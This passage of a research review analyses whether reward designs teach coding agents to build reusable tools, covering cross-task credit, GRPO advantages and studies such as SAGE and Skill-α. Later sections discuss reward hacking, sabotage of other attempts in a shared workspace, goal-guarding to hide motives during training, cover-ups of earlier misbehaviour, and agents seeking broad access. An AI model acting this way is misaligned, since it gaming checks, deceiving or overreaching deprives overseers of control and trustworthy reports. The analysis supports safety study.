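All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small set of runs, chosen for their extreme results, to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the skills, which is equivalent to $p = 0$. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up the attempt writing skills before it had saved a solution. In another task, the skill called for a conversion from millimetres, and the agent followed it and got an answer that was off by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed that task's checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so it is doubtful that this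 was a failure. The clearest success was a skill that listed exactly what the hidden checker tested, which would be useless for any other task.

Leaving skills unopened doesn't explain why Codex and Gemini did worse than they would have with no skills at all. Missing runs account for at most 3 points of the drop, so part of it remains unexplained. The experiment also doesn't test whether a tool saves more effort than it takes to build, because each set of skills served one task, with at most three attempts, and was never reused on a later one. Li and colleagues found that these agents were poor at writing down in advance what they would need, which casts doubt on any large value of $s$ for self-written tools.

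It is uncertain how poor self-written skills are. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that they lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark, which covered seven combinations of model and software. It calls for independent replication. The benchmark's tasks have changed since then. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) shares 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier snapshot of 86, and warns that even some of the shared tasks have changed.

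Agents seem to do better when they can test a skill and revise it. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CoEvoSkills, in which a separate checker diagnoses failures and suggests revisions. The resulting skills reportedly outperform human-written ones. Ding and colleagues also conclude from SkillLearnBench, which has 20 tasks with several variants each so that skills can be reused, that outside feedback keeps errors from building up. Testing and revising a skill takes extra resources, but they find that benchmarks mostly record passes and failures and neglect computing use and delay. They also found no benchmark that follows a skill through repeated rounds of revision. The published work therefore provides much more evidence on whether skills help than on whether they save more resources than they take to build.

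### When a tool becomes a liability

The break-even rule so far assumes that an unneeded tool does no harm. But the team may rename the test database, after which the old script fails or, worse, tests the wrong thing and reports success. An agent may also use a sound script on a task it doesn't fit. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of later tasks and costs $w$ each time, the rule becomes

$$n(ps - qw - m) > c$$

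If the script misleads the agent in one task out of twenty, and the agent loses an hour each time, the expected saving per task falls from 4 minutes to 1. The agent then needs 31 tasks instead of eight to recover the time spent building the script.

Even good skills can make an agent perform worse. In *SkillsBench*, 13 of 87 tasks had lower pass rates with human-selected skills, though by no more than 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, and some directed the agent to software it could not debug.

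Agents are more likely to choose the wrong tools from a larger library. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild (2026)* compared agents on the same 84 tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The right skills were always available, but results fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load them, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. Cai and colleagues had found that a model picked the correct tool about 95% of the time, but it was choosing among tools for six clearly different puzzles.

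An agent could limit these losses by deleting tools that no longer help. By then it has already spent $c$, so it should keep any tool for which $ps$ exceeds $qw + m$, even one that was never worth building. A workspace can therefore fill up with such tools.

The broader access token is much easier to justify. Suppose the agent takes one minute to request it and no effort to keep it, and one task in ten needs it and then goes ten minutes faster. On average, the token saves the minute spent requesting it after a single later task. But this counts only the agent's time and effort. The team has to keep track of who holds the token, and suffers the damage if it leaks or the agent misuses it. Unless somebody makes the agent account for those burdens, its calculation will favour asking for access far more often than the team's would.

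## Which reward reaches the act of building

Suppose the test script does save more work over the ten tasks than it took to write. Training will teach the agent to write such scripts only if the later savings count towards the score of its attempt at the date bug, since it wrote the script during that attempt. The third premise depends on this, but the Amazon training loop scores each task on its own, so the later savings don't count towards that score.

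### The return on an action

The return on an action is the total reward that training credits to it. Let $R_k$ be the reward for task $k$ in a sequence of $K$ tasks. Trainers who want later tasks to count can credit each action in task $k$ with

$$G_k = R_k + \gamma R_{k+1} + \gamma^2 R_{k+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{K-k} R_K$$

The cross-task factor $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only the per-task reward $R_k$ remains, and at 1, every later task counts in full. The factor shrinks later gains just as the one-in-five risk of a reset did in the break-even calculation, but the trainers choose its value.

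Asawa and colleagues give a bug fix a score of 1 if it comes at the first step and subtract 0.025 for each further step. Suppose an agent makes a group of attempts at two bugs in a row, and in half of them it writes a tool while working on the first bug. In those attempts, it fixes both bugs at step 5. In the others, it fixes the first bug immediately but needs 21 steps for the second.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both tasks |
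|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Non-builders | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Group average | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.65 |
| Builders' advantage | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

With per-task reward, everything a builder does in task 1 receives an advantage of −0.05, so training makes building less likely even though builders finish 0.3 ahead over both tasks. If the trainers credit both tasks in full, the same actions receive +0.15 and building becomes more likely. If they weight task 2's reward by $\gamma$, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.2$\gamma$, so training favours building only when $\gamma$ is above 0.25.

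Under per-task reward, the +0.20 goes to what the builders do during task 2, including finding and running the tool. Training can therefore teach an agent to use tools without giving it any incentive to make them.

Cross-task credit also can't reinforce building unless some attempts include it. If an agent builds in only one attempt in a hundred, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no builder, and those groups provide no training signal for building. A lone builder receives a large advantage (+0.26 with full credit), but few groups contain one.

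*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this return to train an agent on sequences of three related tasks, such as chores in a simulated household. After each task except the last, the agent rewrites a document of lessons, which is all it carries into the next task. Lu and colleagues credit solving a task with that task's reward alone, and writing the document with only the rewards from later tasks, weighted 0.6 for the next task and 0.36 for the one after. They argue that combining all the rewards into one sum would confuse how well the agent solved a task with how useful its notes were. They then subtract from each credit the average across eight attempts at the same point in the sequence, calculated separately for solving and writing.

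When Lu and colleagues varied the factor between 0.3 and 0.7, the training scores differed by only about one percentage point. A likely reason is that the agent writes the document after the task is scored, so writing doesn't reduce its reward and any factor above 0 favours useful notes. Making a tool in the middle of a task reduces reward that later tasks must make up, so the factor can determine whether training favours it. Their method gives an agent no credit from later tasks for extra steps spent exploring the household to improve its notes, because it treats exploring as part of solving the current task. It doesn't penalise those steps either, as long as the agent still completes the task.

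Other methods draw the connection in their own ways. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, discount reward across repeated attempts at one task, while SAGE, the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), adds a bonus for a skill that a later successful task uses. The method in *MAGE* (2026) pays for improvement from one episode to the next. In the two-task example, its rule would credit an action in task 1 with

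$$R_1 + \gamma(R_2 - R_1) = (1 - \gamma)R_1 + \gamma R_2$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight on the first score approaches 0, and so does the weight on the effort of building. An agent trained this way could learn to build tools that take more effort than they save.

### When effort is free

Most of the coding rewards described so far are pass or fail. With per-task reward, as in the date-bug example, they barely change an agent's tendency to build tools, provided that agents that build tools pass as often as those that don't. Limits on time or steps discourage building slightly, because an agent that is still polishing its script when it reaches the limit fails the task.

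If the trainers add cross-task credit but keep the pass-or-fail score, the reward counts the benefit of building but doesn't penalize the effort. A script that takes an hour to write and raises the chance of passing the next task by one percentage point gets a positive advantage. The agent can then learn to build even though building wastes effort overall, so the third premise can hold where the second fails.

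A grader can also reward building before any later task takes place. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually bring in and immediately rewards the action based on that prediction. Training would then favour actions with good long-term consequences, even though those consequences hadn't happened yet. A code reviewer who gives extra marks for reusable scripts does something similar on a small scale. The agent receives the marks in task 1, so per-task reward is enough to teach it to build. But it learns to build whatever the reviewer expects to be reusable, which may not be what later tasks need.

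### One workspace for a whole group

So far, each attempt has had its own workspace. Suppose instead that the trainers run all the attempts in a group in the same repository, so that any tool one attempt builds is available to all of them in task 2. Every attempt then scores 0.9 on the second bug. The builders' total is 1.8 and the non-builders' is 1.9, for an average of 1.85. The builders' advantage is −0.05, the same as under per-task reward, even though the trainers now credit both tasks in full. The tool raises the group average by as much as it raises the builders' scores, so subtracting the average cancels the benefit.

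This result depends on comparing attempts only with others in their group. If the trainers subtracted a fixed number instead, such as the agent's average score last week, an attempt would gain from building whenever nobody else in its group was going to do it. With eight attempts that each build one time in ten, there is a 48% chance that none of the other seven builds. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 0.48, or about 0.19, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. If each builds half the time, the chance is below 1% and the gain almost vanishes. Training would push the agent towards building in about 18% of attempts, the point at which gain and cost are equal. (This assumes that one tool is as good as several.)

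A shared workspace also makes it possible for one attempt to lower the scores of others. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, raises the possibility in an appendix to *Fitness-Seekers* that GRPO would select for sabotage if one attempt found a way to do this to the rest of its group. Suppose one of eight attempts breaks the shared test database after finishing with it, and the other seven drop from 0.9 to 0.5 on the second bug. The average falls to 0.55, and the attempt that broke the database gets an advantage of +0.35, even though its own score is still 0.9.

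Lu and colleagues avoid both effects, since each of their eight attempts starts with an empty document and keeps its own.

### Short-sighted learners that invest anyway

If per-task reward gives no credit for later tasks, it seems safe to expect that an agent trained on it won't learn to give up reward on the current task to do better on later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this expectation on very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change, sometimes a welcome one, that a learning system's own behaviour causes in its later inputs. A news recommender causes such a shift if it drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A coding agent causes one if it leaves a script in the repository, because it then meets the next task in a different workspace.

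Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. In the two-task example with per-task reward, the incentive to build is present but supposedly hidden.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous choice:

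| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did in the previous round, cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round, so cooperating corresponds to building a tool. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that only the present round counts, and the agent passes the test if it defects.

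Plain learners almost always passed. They used a policy gradient, a family of methods that includes GRPO and makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Carlsmith considers a similar choice, between 1 point for today's agent and 10 for tomorrow's, and wonders whether such training might still favour cooperation. An agent that happens to begin on a good day gets more reward than expected, so training could reinforce the policy that led it there. This can happen in a single update, but a good start raises the reward for cooperating and defecting by the same amount. Over many rounds it therefore favours neither, and the extra immediate reward for defecting decides the outcome.

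Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It is a kind of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learners while they learn. The rewards and the discount factor of 0 stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

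One cause is that the outer process has a longer time horizon than the learners. It ranks them by their reward in the last round of an interval, and a learner gets one point more in that round if it cooperated in the round before. But this can't explain why cooperation also appeared when replacement followed every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process also exploits a correlation between rounds. A learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous one too, so cooperators are more likely to get the extra point.

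To isolate the correlation, they tried Q-learning without any population. The agent keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so cooperating averages close to 0 and defecting close to −½. The averages can then credit the present action with a benefit that came from the previous one. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. This required a low initial average for defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. From ordinary starting points the agent always learned to defect.

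Their remedy is context swapping. Several learners each work in their own copy of the environment, and after each round every learner moves to the next copy. A learner that cooperates therefore raises the score of the competitor that takes its place, as happens when a group shares a workspace. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain learners, except in a population of ten with replacement after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

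Swapping did not help in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in similar ones and affects which readers come back. Population-based training made recommenders predict clicks more accurately, but it also made them change readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When compared with ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy, they caused more change only if they predicted over 60% of clicks correctly. Krueger and colleagues believe swapping suits this setting badly because the copies of the service drift apart, and a recommender that moves between them needs to behave differently in each.

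These learners are tiny, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma has only one adjustable number, but the results still give a reason to look beyond the reward formula when judging what a coding agent's training favours. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of an agent with per-task reward and releases the one that does best on long chains of tasks in a persistent workspace. This choice is an outer process that favours versions that happen to build useful tools. Carlsmith expects such outer processes to be much weaker than training updates in many cases. Choosing among twenty versions can only select from habits they already have, whereas training adjusts the agent's behaviour after every group of attempts.

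### Agents that want reward from later episodes

So far the agent hasn't needed to know anything about reward. But a capable language model might understand that training will score its work and come to want a high score for its own sake. Redwood Research reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to engage in reward hacking (scoring well in ways their developers did not intend) because it raises their score.

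An agent that wants reward needs some notion of which reward is its own. An on-episode reward seeker wants only the reward that training will use to reinforce its present actions. A beyond-episode reward seeker has a broader idea of itself, for instance as every copy of the model with the same parameters, and wants reward for all of them. If the trainers score the ten tasks separately, the on-episode seeker has no reason to write a script for task 6 while it is working on the date bug. The beyond-episode seeker does, because another copy of it will probably get task 6. Context swapping would not discourage it from writing the script, because it wants its successor to do well.

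Models might start reinforcement learning with the broader idea. They learn from human writing, which usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers often train them to have one stable character across all conversations. There is also weak experimental evidence. Researchers deliberately trained a model to reward-hack, then asked it to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model reasoned about how to make the detector worse, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode. A model trained to misbehave this way may not be typical.

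Whether a beyond-episode motive survives training depends on whether acting on it lowers reward. It does when episodes interact and the trainers reward each one separately. If several copies of an agent work on one codebase and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help with another's part finishes its own more slowly and earns less reward, like the builder with an advantage of −0.05. Another example is confession training, in which the model gets a separate reward, in a separate episode, for reporting honestly on how it behaved in an earlier one. A model with a beyond-episode motive might cover up the earlier misbehaviour so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, but it would lose reward for the dishonest report. Leaving hints for future episodes also takes effort, and a monitor may occasionally penalise it.

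When training includes a full reset after every attempt, episodes have few ways to affect each other, so this pressure is weak or absent. Resets therefore have two opposing effects. They stop an agent from learning through experience that tools are useful later, but they also remove most of the situations in which wanting reward for later episodes would lower its current reward. A pass-or-fail score similarly lets an agent put unlimited effort into helping its successors without losing reward, as long as its own task still passes.

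Even where the pressure exists, training may remove the behaviour but leave the motive. An agent that understood it was being trained could act like an on-episode seeker throughout training to keep its broader aim and pursue it afterwards. Alignment researchers call this goal-guarding. The agent would have to recognise how training would change it, plan how to avoid that change, and carry out the plan consistently.

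Training seems more likely to change the motive than to teach the agent to hide it. Both kinds of agent already want reward and differ only in how much of it they count as theirs, so a small adjustment could turn one into the other, particularly if the model is unsure what "itself" refers to. An agent with the broader aim would also have many opportunities to reveal it, because chances to help another copy come up constantly. An agent that wants to make unlimited paperclips has fewer, because it knows it can't make much progress toward that goal during training. Thinking about later episodes also takes up reasoning that could have gone into the present one.

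Some considerations favor a broader aim. A goal-guarding agent would try to pass the tests that developers run before release, whereas an on-episode reward seeker has no reason to care whether it is released. Any reward seeker also has to think about how its work is scored, which gives it some of the understanding that goal-guarding requires. Aims can also change after release, since an agent that writes notes for later copies of itself may gradually persuade them to care about each other's success. But if developers keep training the model while it is in use, that training might push it back towards the narrower aim, because its episodes would interact.

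One published estimate, which its author calls tentative, gives the probability of each kind of reward seeker if near-future models do seek reward. It assigns 55% to on-episode seekers, 25% to beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode seekers that don't. On-episode seekers lead mainly because the author expects these models to be bad at goal-guarding, their idea of themselves to be easy to change, and their training episodes to interact at least somewhat. Developers could make the last expectation false by continuing to isolate episodes from one another. The percentages are also judgements, not results from an experiment that measured how often each motive appears.

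It is also disputed whether agents would keep planning past the end of a training episode. Training teaches an agent to plan over hundreds of steps within an episode. If the real repository has no clear boundary between tasks, the agent might plan the same way from one task into the next. The objection is that training would gradually shorten the agent's planning horizon to the length of an episode. That is plausible if planning too far ahead reduces reward, but if it doesn't, the reward doesn't favor a shorter horizon.

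### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that reward on the episode is only one of several things a trained agent might want, and calls agents that want any of them "fitness-seekers". A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, meaning that developers end up using its way of behaving, or it wants something that closely brings this about, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected so that it can achieve something else. Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking the simpler motive, because the schemer's reasoning about its further aim never changes what it does during training and might fade away.

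The group includes agents that want the return on the particular action they are taking, and agents that want influence over how the model behaves once it is in use, even at the expense of reward. Applied to the script, the definitions give different predictions:

| What the agent wants | Each task scored separately | One reward for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Doesn't build for later tasks | Builds if the script pays overall |
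| Return on the action | Doesn't build for later tasks | Builds if the script pays overall |
| Reward beyond the episode | Builds if it expects copies of itself to benefit | Builds, and may build for work after the tenth task |
| Influence after release | Builds if it expects developers to keep agents that build | The same |

These predictions follow from idealised definitions, and Redwood Research expects real agents to have mixed motives. The first two rows match because an action's return equals the episode's reward when the only reward comes at the end. They can differ if training gives a reward after every task, because the return on an action in task 6 then excludes the rewards from tasks 1 to 5.

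The last row matters most for the broader access token. An agent that wants influence would ask for the token if developers seemed to like agents that equip themselves, and wouldn't ask if the request looked alarming. Redwood Research thinks developers would probably notice an agent that wants reward on the episode. They could offer it real control over its own training inside a sealed environment, and it would likely set its reward to the maximum even if that meant never being released, whereas an agent that wants influence would decline. Developers who kept retraining until the warning signs disappeared might therefore end up with an agent that wants influence, or with a schemer.

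Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claims that misalignment in present models increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. It cites models that write the expected test answers directly into their code, train on test data or play down problems in their work, but concedes that this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent. Each of these raises the score on the current task without requiring the agent to give up reward now for the sake of a later task, so they show little about how far ahead such an agent looks.

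That depends partly on where the agent believes its episode ends, which needn't be at the end of a task. Developers might calculate a reward long after the work is done, a possibility Redwood Research discusses as "retroactive reward". A company that deploys the agent in its repository may give it no reward, and the agent may still behave as if it were in training. If it believes its episode ends once the date bug is fixed, it has no use for the broader token. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it has the same reason to ask for the token as an agent that wants reward from every copy of itself.

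## What training on chains of tasks has taught agents

A reward that counts later tasks may still not teach an agent to build tools for them, for instance if a tool seldom determines whether a task succeeds. Finding out what an agent learns therefore takes experiments. The experiment closest to the ten-task repository tested SAGE, the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, by a team mostly at Amazon's cloud division.

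### Functions that outlast a task

The SAGE agent trains in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Gmail and the payment service Venmo, with more than 100 simulated users. The agent acts by writing short Python snippets that can call any of 457 commands. A hand-written program then inspects the apps' state and scores how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The 750 tasks are grouped into scenarios of three tasks that have similar instructions but different users.

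The agent usually defines a function that combines several commands, then calls the function. If the function runs without an error, the software saves it in a skill library. In training, the agent does two tasks from the same scenario in a row. The library is empty at the start of the first task, and the second task starts with any functions saved during the first.

In one scenario, the user wants to text every parent and sibling who has no Venmo account. The trained agent wrote five functions, including one that finds contacts by their relationship to the user. When the next task was to send a similar message to siblings and roommates, it called all five. Two of them log in to an app. In the researchers' example of a login function, the code looks up the current user's password each time it runs, so the library would contain a way to log in but no password.

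As with the Minecraft programs in *Voyager*, the agent has to carry out the steps anyway, so the only extra work is making the function general enough for another user's task.

### One group under three reward rules

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores on the two tasks. SAGE credits the agent's actions in each task with

$$R_1 = r_1 + b_1, \qquad R_2 = r_2 + b_2$$

The bonus $b_2$ is 1 if the agent fully completes the second task and uses a function from the first along the way. The bonus $b_1$ is 1 if, in addition, it fully completed the first task. Otherwise the bonuses are 0. (An agent that ends a task without writing any code also loses a point.)

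The researchers trained two other versions for comparison. One has no bonuses, so it uses per-task reward. The other adds a point to each task's reward when the agent fully completes both tasks, whether or not it reused a function. This chain bonus is cross-task credit based only on outcomes.

All three versions compare eight attempts at the same pair of tasks and subtract the group's average separately for each task. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical group of four attempts. Each cell in the last three columns gives the advantage for the first task, then the second.

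| Attempt | Scores | Reused a function | SAGE | No bonus | Chain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes | +0.875, +0.625 | +0.125, +0.125 | +0.625, +0.625 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | No | −0.125, −0.375 | +0.125, +0.125 | +0.625, +0.625 |
| 3 | 1 and 0.5 | Yes | −0.125, −0.875 | +0.125, −0.375 | −0.375, −0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 1 | Yes | −0.625, +0.625 | −0.375, +0.125 | −0.875, −0.375 |

Attempt 2 completed both tasks, but SAGE makes its actions less likely because the agent did not reuse its own functions. The other two rules treat attempts 1 and 2 the same. SAGE therefore rewards reuse directly, in addition to rewarding any success that reuse brings.

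The bonus is also a full point whether the function saved ten steps or none, and the three rules deduct nothing for the effort of writing it. The agent can learn from SAGE to write functions it will use again, but not to judge whether a function will help enough to justify that effort.

### What produced the gains

The team started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, and first trained it to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 24 scenarios and tested it on 56 new ones, which contained 168 tasks. The table gives the average number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model writes per task.

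| Training | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three solved | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| Imitation, then SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| The same agent, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
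| Imitation, then chains with no bonus | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Imitation, then chains with the chain bonus | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |

SAGE solved about five more of the 56 scenarios than GRPO without a library, and used 59% fewer tokens. On a harder test with two apps absent from training, SAGE solved 32.4% of scenarios, compared with 26.9% for GRPO.

The saving in tokens came from imitation. An agent trained only to imitate Claude wrote 1,340 tokens per task, and one that was then also trained with ordinary GRPO, without a library, wrote 1,284, fewer than SAGE. Claude used 1,542 without a library, so the model had probably learned to work more tersely.

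The empty-library test is better evidence about the functions themselves. Taking them away cost the SAGE agent about four extra steps per task, so it evidently did save work by reusing them. But the agent that trained without a library took only 12.8 steps. SAGE's agent seems to have come to rely on its functions, and with them it was barely faster than an agent that had never had any. (The comparison is a little unfair to SAGE, which also solved more tasks, and the additional ones may have taken more steps.)

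The agent solved 72.0% of tasks with the library's functions and 71.4% without them, a difference of only one task in 168, but it completed about three more scenarios with them. The tasks it solved with the library must have been concentrated in fewer scenarios. This could happen if a good function helped with every task in its scenario and a bad one caused several to fail.

Reinforcement learning made the library more useful. After imitation alone, having the functions raised the share of completed scenarios by 1.8 points and saved 2.1 steps per task. After SAGE, the gains were 5.9 points and 3.9 steps. Compared with the original model, the SAGE agent wrote fewer functions, used more of them, and was more than twice as likely to complete a task in which it used one. So training with this reward taught the agent to be more selective about its tools rather than to accumulate them.

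The original model wrote so many functions because it was prompted to. Its instructions were to define a new function whenever the library had no suitable one, give it a generic name, and use parameters in place of fixed values such as an email address. They ended with a reminder to use the library and define new functions "rather than calling APIs directly". The imitation data reinforced this habit. The team kept Claude's runs only from scenarios in which at least the first two tasks succeeded, reasoning that a failure on the second often meant the first had produced a faulty function. So before the agent received any reward, it was already in the habit of writing functions and had many examples of how to write them well.

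The two comparison versions bear most directly on the third premise. They differ only in the chain bonus, which gives both tasks extra credit when both succeed, so success on the second task can raise the credit for the first. The version with the bonus used functions notably less than the version without it, and took 15.7 steps per task against 13.1. If cross-task credit taught agents to build, the version with the bonus should have used functions more. The researchers suspect that many early successes involved no reuse, so the bonus reinforced working without the library.

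A second reason may be that the chain bonus rewards only success, while reuse saved the agent steps but barely affected whether it succeeded. If the reward had included a penalty for each step, as the bug-fixing score of Asawa and colleagues does, reuse would have raised the agent's reward. Nobody tested this version.

These comparisons are also uncertain because the gap between SAGE and the other two rules is only two or three scenarios out of 56. The error margins come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

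### Longer chains and larger libraries

By the break-even rule, a tool is worth more when more tasks follow it, so a longer chain should encourage agents to build tools. When SAGE trained an agent on all three tasks of a scenario in a row, the share of completed scenarios fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, and the agent's output rose from 1,475 to 2,585 tokens per task.

They offer two explanations. The agent writes most of the useful functions during the first task, so that task gets most of the bonuses for building, while later tasks get the bonuses for reuse. By the third task, each attempt in a group also has a different library, which makes the attempts harder to compare. The reward rule may have contributed too. It gives a task one point whether its functions help one later task succeed or several, so a longer chain adds chances to earn the point without making it larger.

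The results of training on chains also depended heavily on what the agent could do beforehand. A model that rarely writes a working function has few successes for training to reinforce. Without the imitation stage, SAGE completed 25.6% of scenarios. It completed 53.6% when the model first imitated its own successful runs, and 55.3% after a round of ordinary reinforcement learning in the same format.

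In these tests the software gave the agent only functions from the current scenario, so it never had to search. The team tried three ways of doing without that help. Matching the wording of the new task to earlier tasks worked almost as well, with success on 60.1% of scenarios, because tasks in a scenario are worded so alike. When all the stored functions were searched for the five most relevant, the agent solved 66.3% of tasks, fewer than the 71.4% it solved with no library. An agent in a real repository is closer to the case where all the functions are searched, since nobody sorts its old scripts by the task they will suit.

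### Paying for reuse and for better notes

Rewarding an agent only for success gives it no incentive to solve tasks in reusable ways. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point and adds such an incentive. With its method, ReuseRL, the agent reuses a pattern of actions, such as exploring a room, taking an object, heating it and delivering it. The method does not involve stored tools.

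After each batch of attempts, the training software looks for sequences that recur among the successful ones and puts them in a dictionary. It then counts the smallest number of dictionary entries, $k$, that spell out each successful attempt. With a limit of $T$ steps per attempt, a success earns

$$1 - \lambda \frac{k}{T}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $T$ is 30 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A success of twelve actions that consists of three familiar sequences earns 0.95, while twelve actions that match no sequence earn 0.80. A plain penalty on length would treat the two alike. Xu and colleagues report more successes than with plain GRPO or a length penalty, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, in three text-based environments. An agent trained this way makes nothing for a later task, so the result isn't evidence of investment. But it is another case in which researchers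 who wanted reuse found success too weak a signal and paid for reuse separately.

In *Skill1*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to derive all the rewards from task success. They train one model to search a library of written advice, choose an entry, use it, and write a new entry after the attempt. The library persists from task to task throughout training and can hold 5,000 entries. The model's reward for using an entry is the score of the attempt. The software also keeps a running average, for each entry, of the scores of attempts in which it came up, and rewards the model for ranking entries by these averages when it chooses.

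Writing is harder to credit. Ideally the reward would depend on how much the new entry helps later, but, as Shi and colleagues put it, "that future outcome is unavailable at training time". They use a stand-in:

$$R_{\text{write}} = r - \hat{U}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\hat{U}$ is the highest running average among the entries the search returned. If that average is 0.7, the writer receives +0.3 for a success and −0.7 for a failure. The idea is that a success is worth writing down when the library has a poor record.

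Both numbers are already fixed when the model starts to write, so clear advice and nonsense written after the same attempt would earn the same credit. The model can't learn from this reward what makes an entry useful later, except by accident. Much of the quality control comes from the software, which accepts entries only from successful attempts and, when the library is full, deletes entries with a poor record or little use.

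The system as a whole works well. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it succeeded on 97.5% of tasks, against 90.8% for the best method without a library. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it reached 82.9% against 72.8%. Shi and colleagues also report that removing any one of the reward signals weakens choosing, using and writing alike. A library isn't sufficient by itself, though. GRPO combined with the memory software Mem0 managed 54.7% in ALFWorld, well below the 77.6% of GRPO alone. (They took most of these comparison figures from earlier papers, so the conditions may differ.)

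*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skill-α, a method that measures the usefulness of advice during training. A small model, the writer, reads a document or records of past attempts and edits a page of advice for a worker, GPT-4o, which doesn't change. After each edit, the worker tries a related problem, which the writer never sees, with the old advice and with the new. The edit earns a reward of 1 if the new advice gets a better result and 0 if it doesn't. The writer may also leave the page alone, which earns 1 if none of the other proposed edits in its group helped.

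The comparison with the old advice was essential. The table shows success rates on new problems in three benchmarks, which cover spreadsheets, customer service and reasoning from documents.

| Advice given to GPT-4o | Documents | Spreadsheets | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.57% | 18.00% | 33.33% |
| Writer trained by imitation only | 3.46% | 15.50% | 44.17% |
| Writer rewarded for the worker's result alone | 3.68% | 17.00% | 46.67% |
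| Writer rewarded for improving the result | 10.38% | 27.50% | 55.83% |
| The same, but unable to merge or delete advice | 4.74% | 20.00% | 39.17% |

A writer that had only imitated a stronger model made the worker worse on two of the three benchmarks. Rewarding the writer whenever the worker did well changed little, since the worker often succeeds or fails regardless of the advice. Rewarding the writer for improvement in the worker's results made the advice useful on all three. This is good evidence that a model can learn from later results to write something useful for another task. The last row also shows a drawback of accumulation. When the writer could not tidy up, its advice for customer service was less useful than that of the writer with no reinforcement learning.

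The writer's training also helped on a fourth benchmark, which had not been used in that training. Its advice raised GPT-4o's success rate by 1.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 4.0. No other method of writing advice raised both models' success rates.

Still, Skill-α's writer has no task of its own, so it gives up no reward by working only on advice. An agent fixing the date bug has to decide whether to spend steps on a script.

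### Investing in information

An agent that gets several tries at one task faces a trade-off between present and later reward. Jiang and colleagues study this case with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts, all from the same starting state, and stops when it succeeds. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, then starts the next attempt with the record of earlier attempts and its reflections in context.

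LaMer applies the cross-task return to attempts. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)}$$

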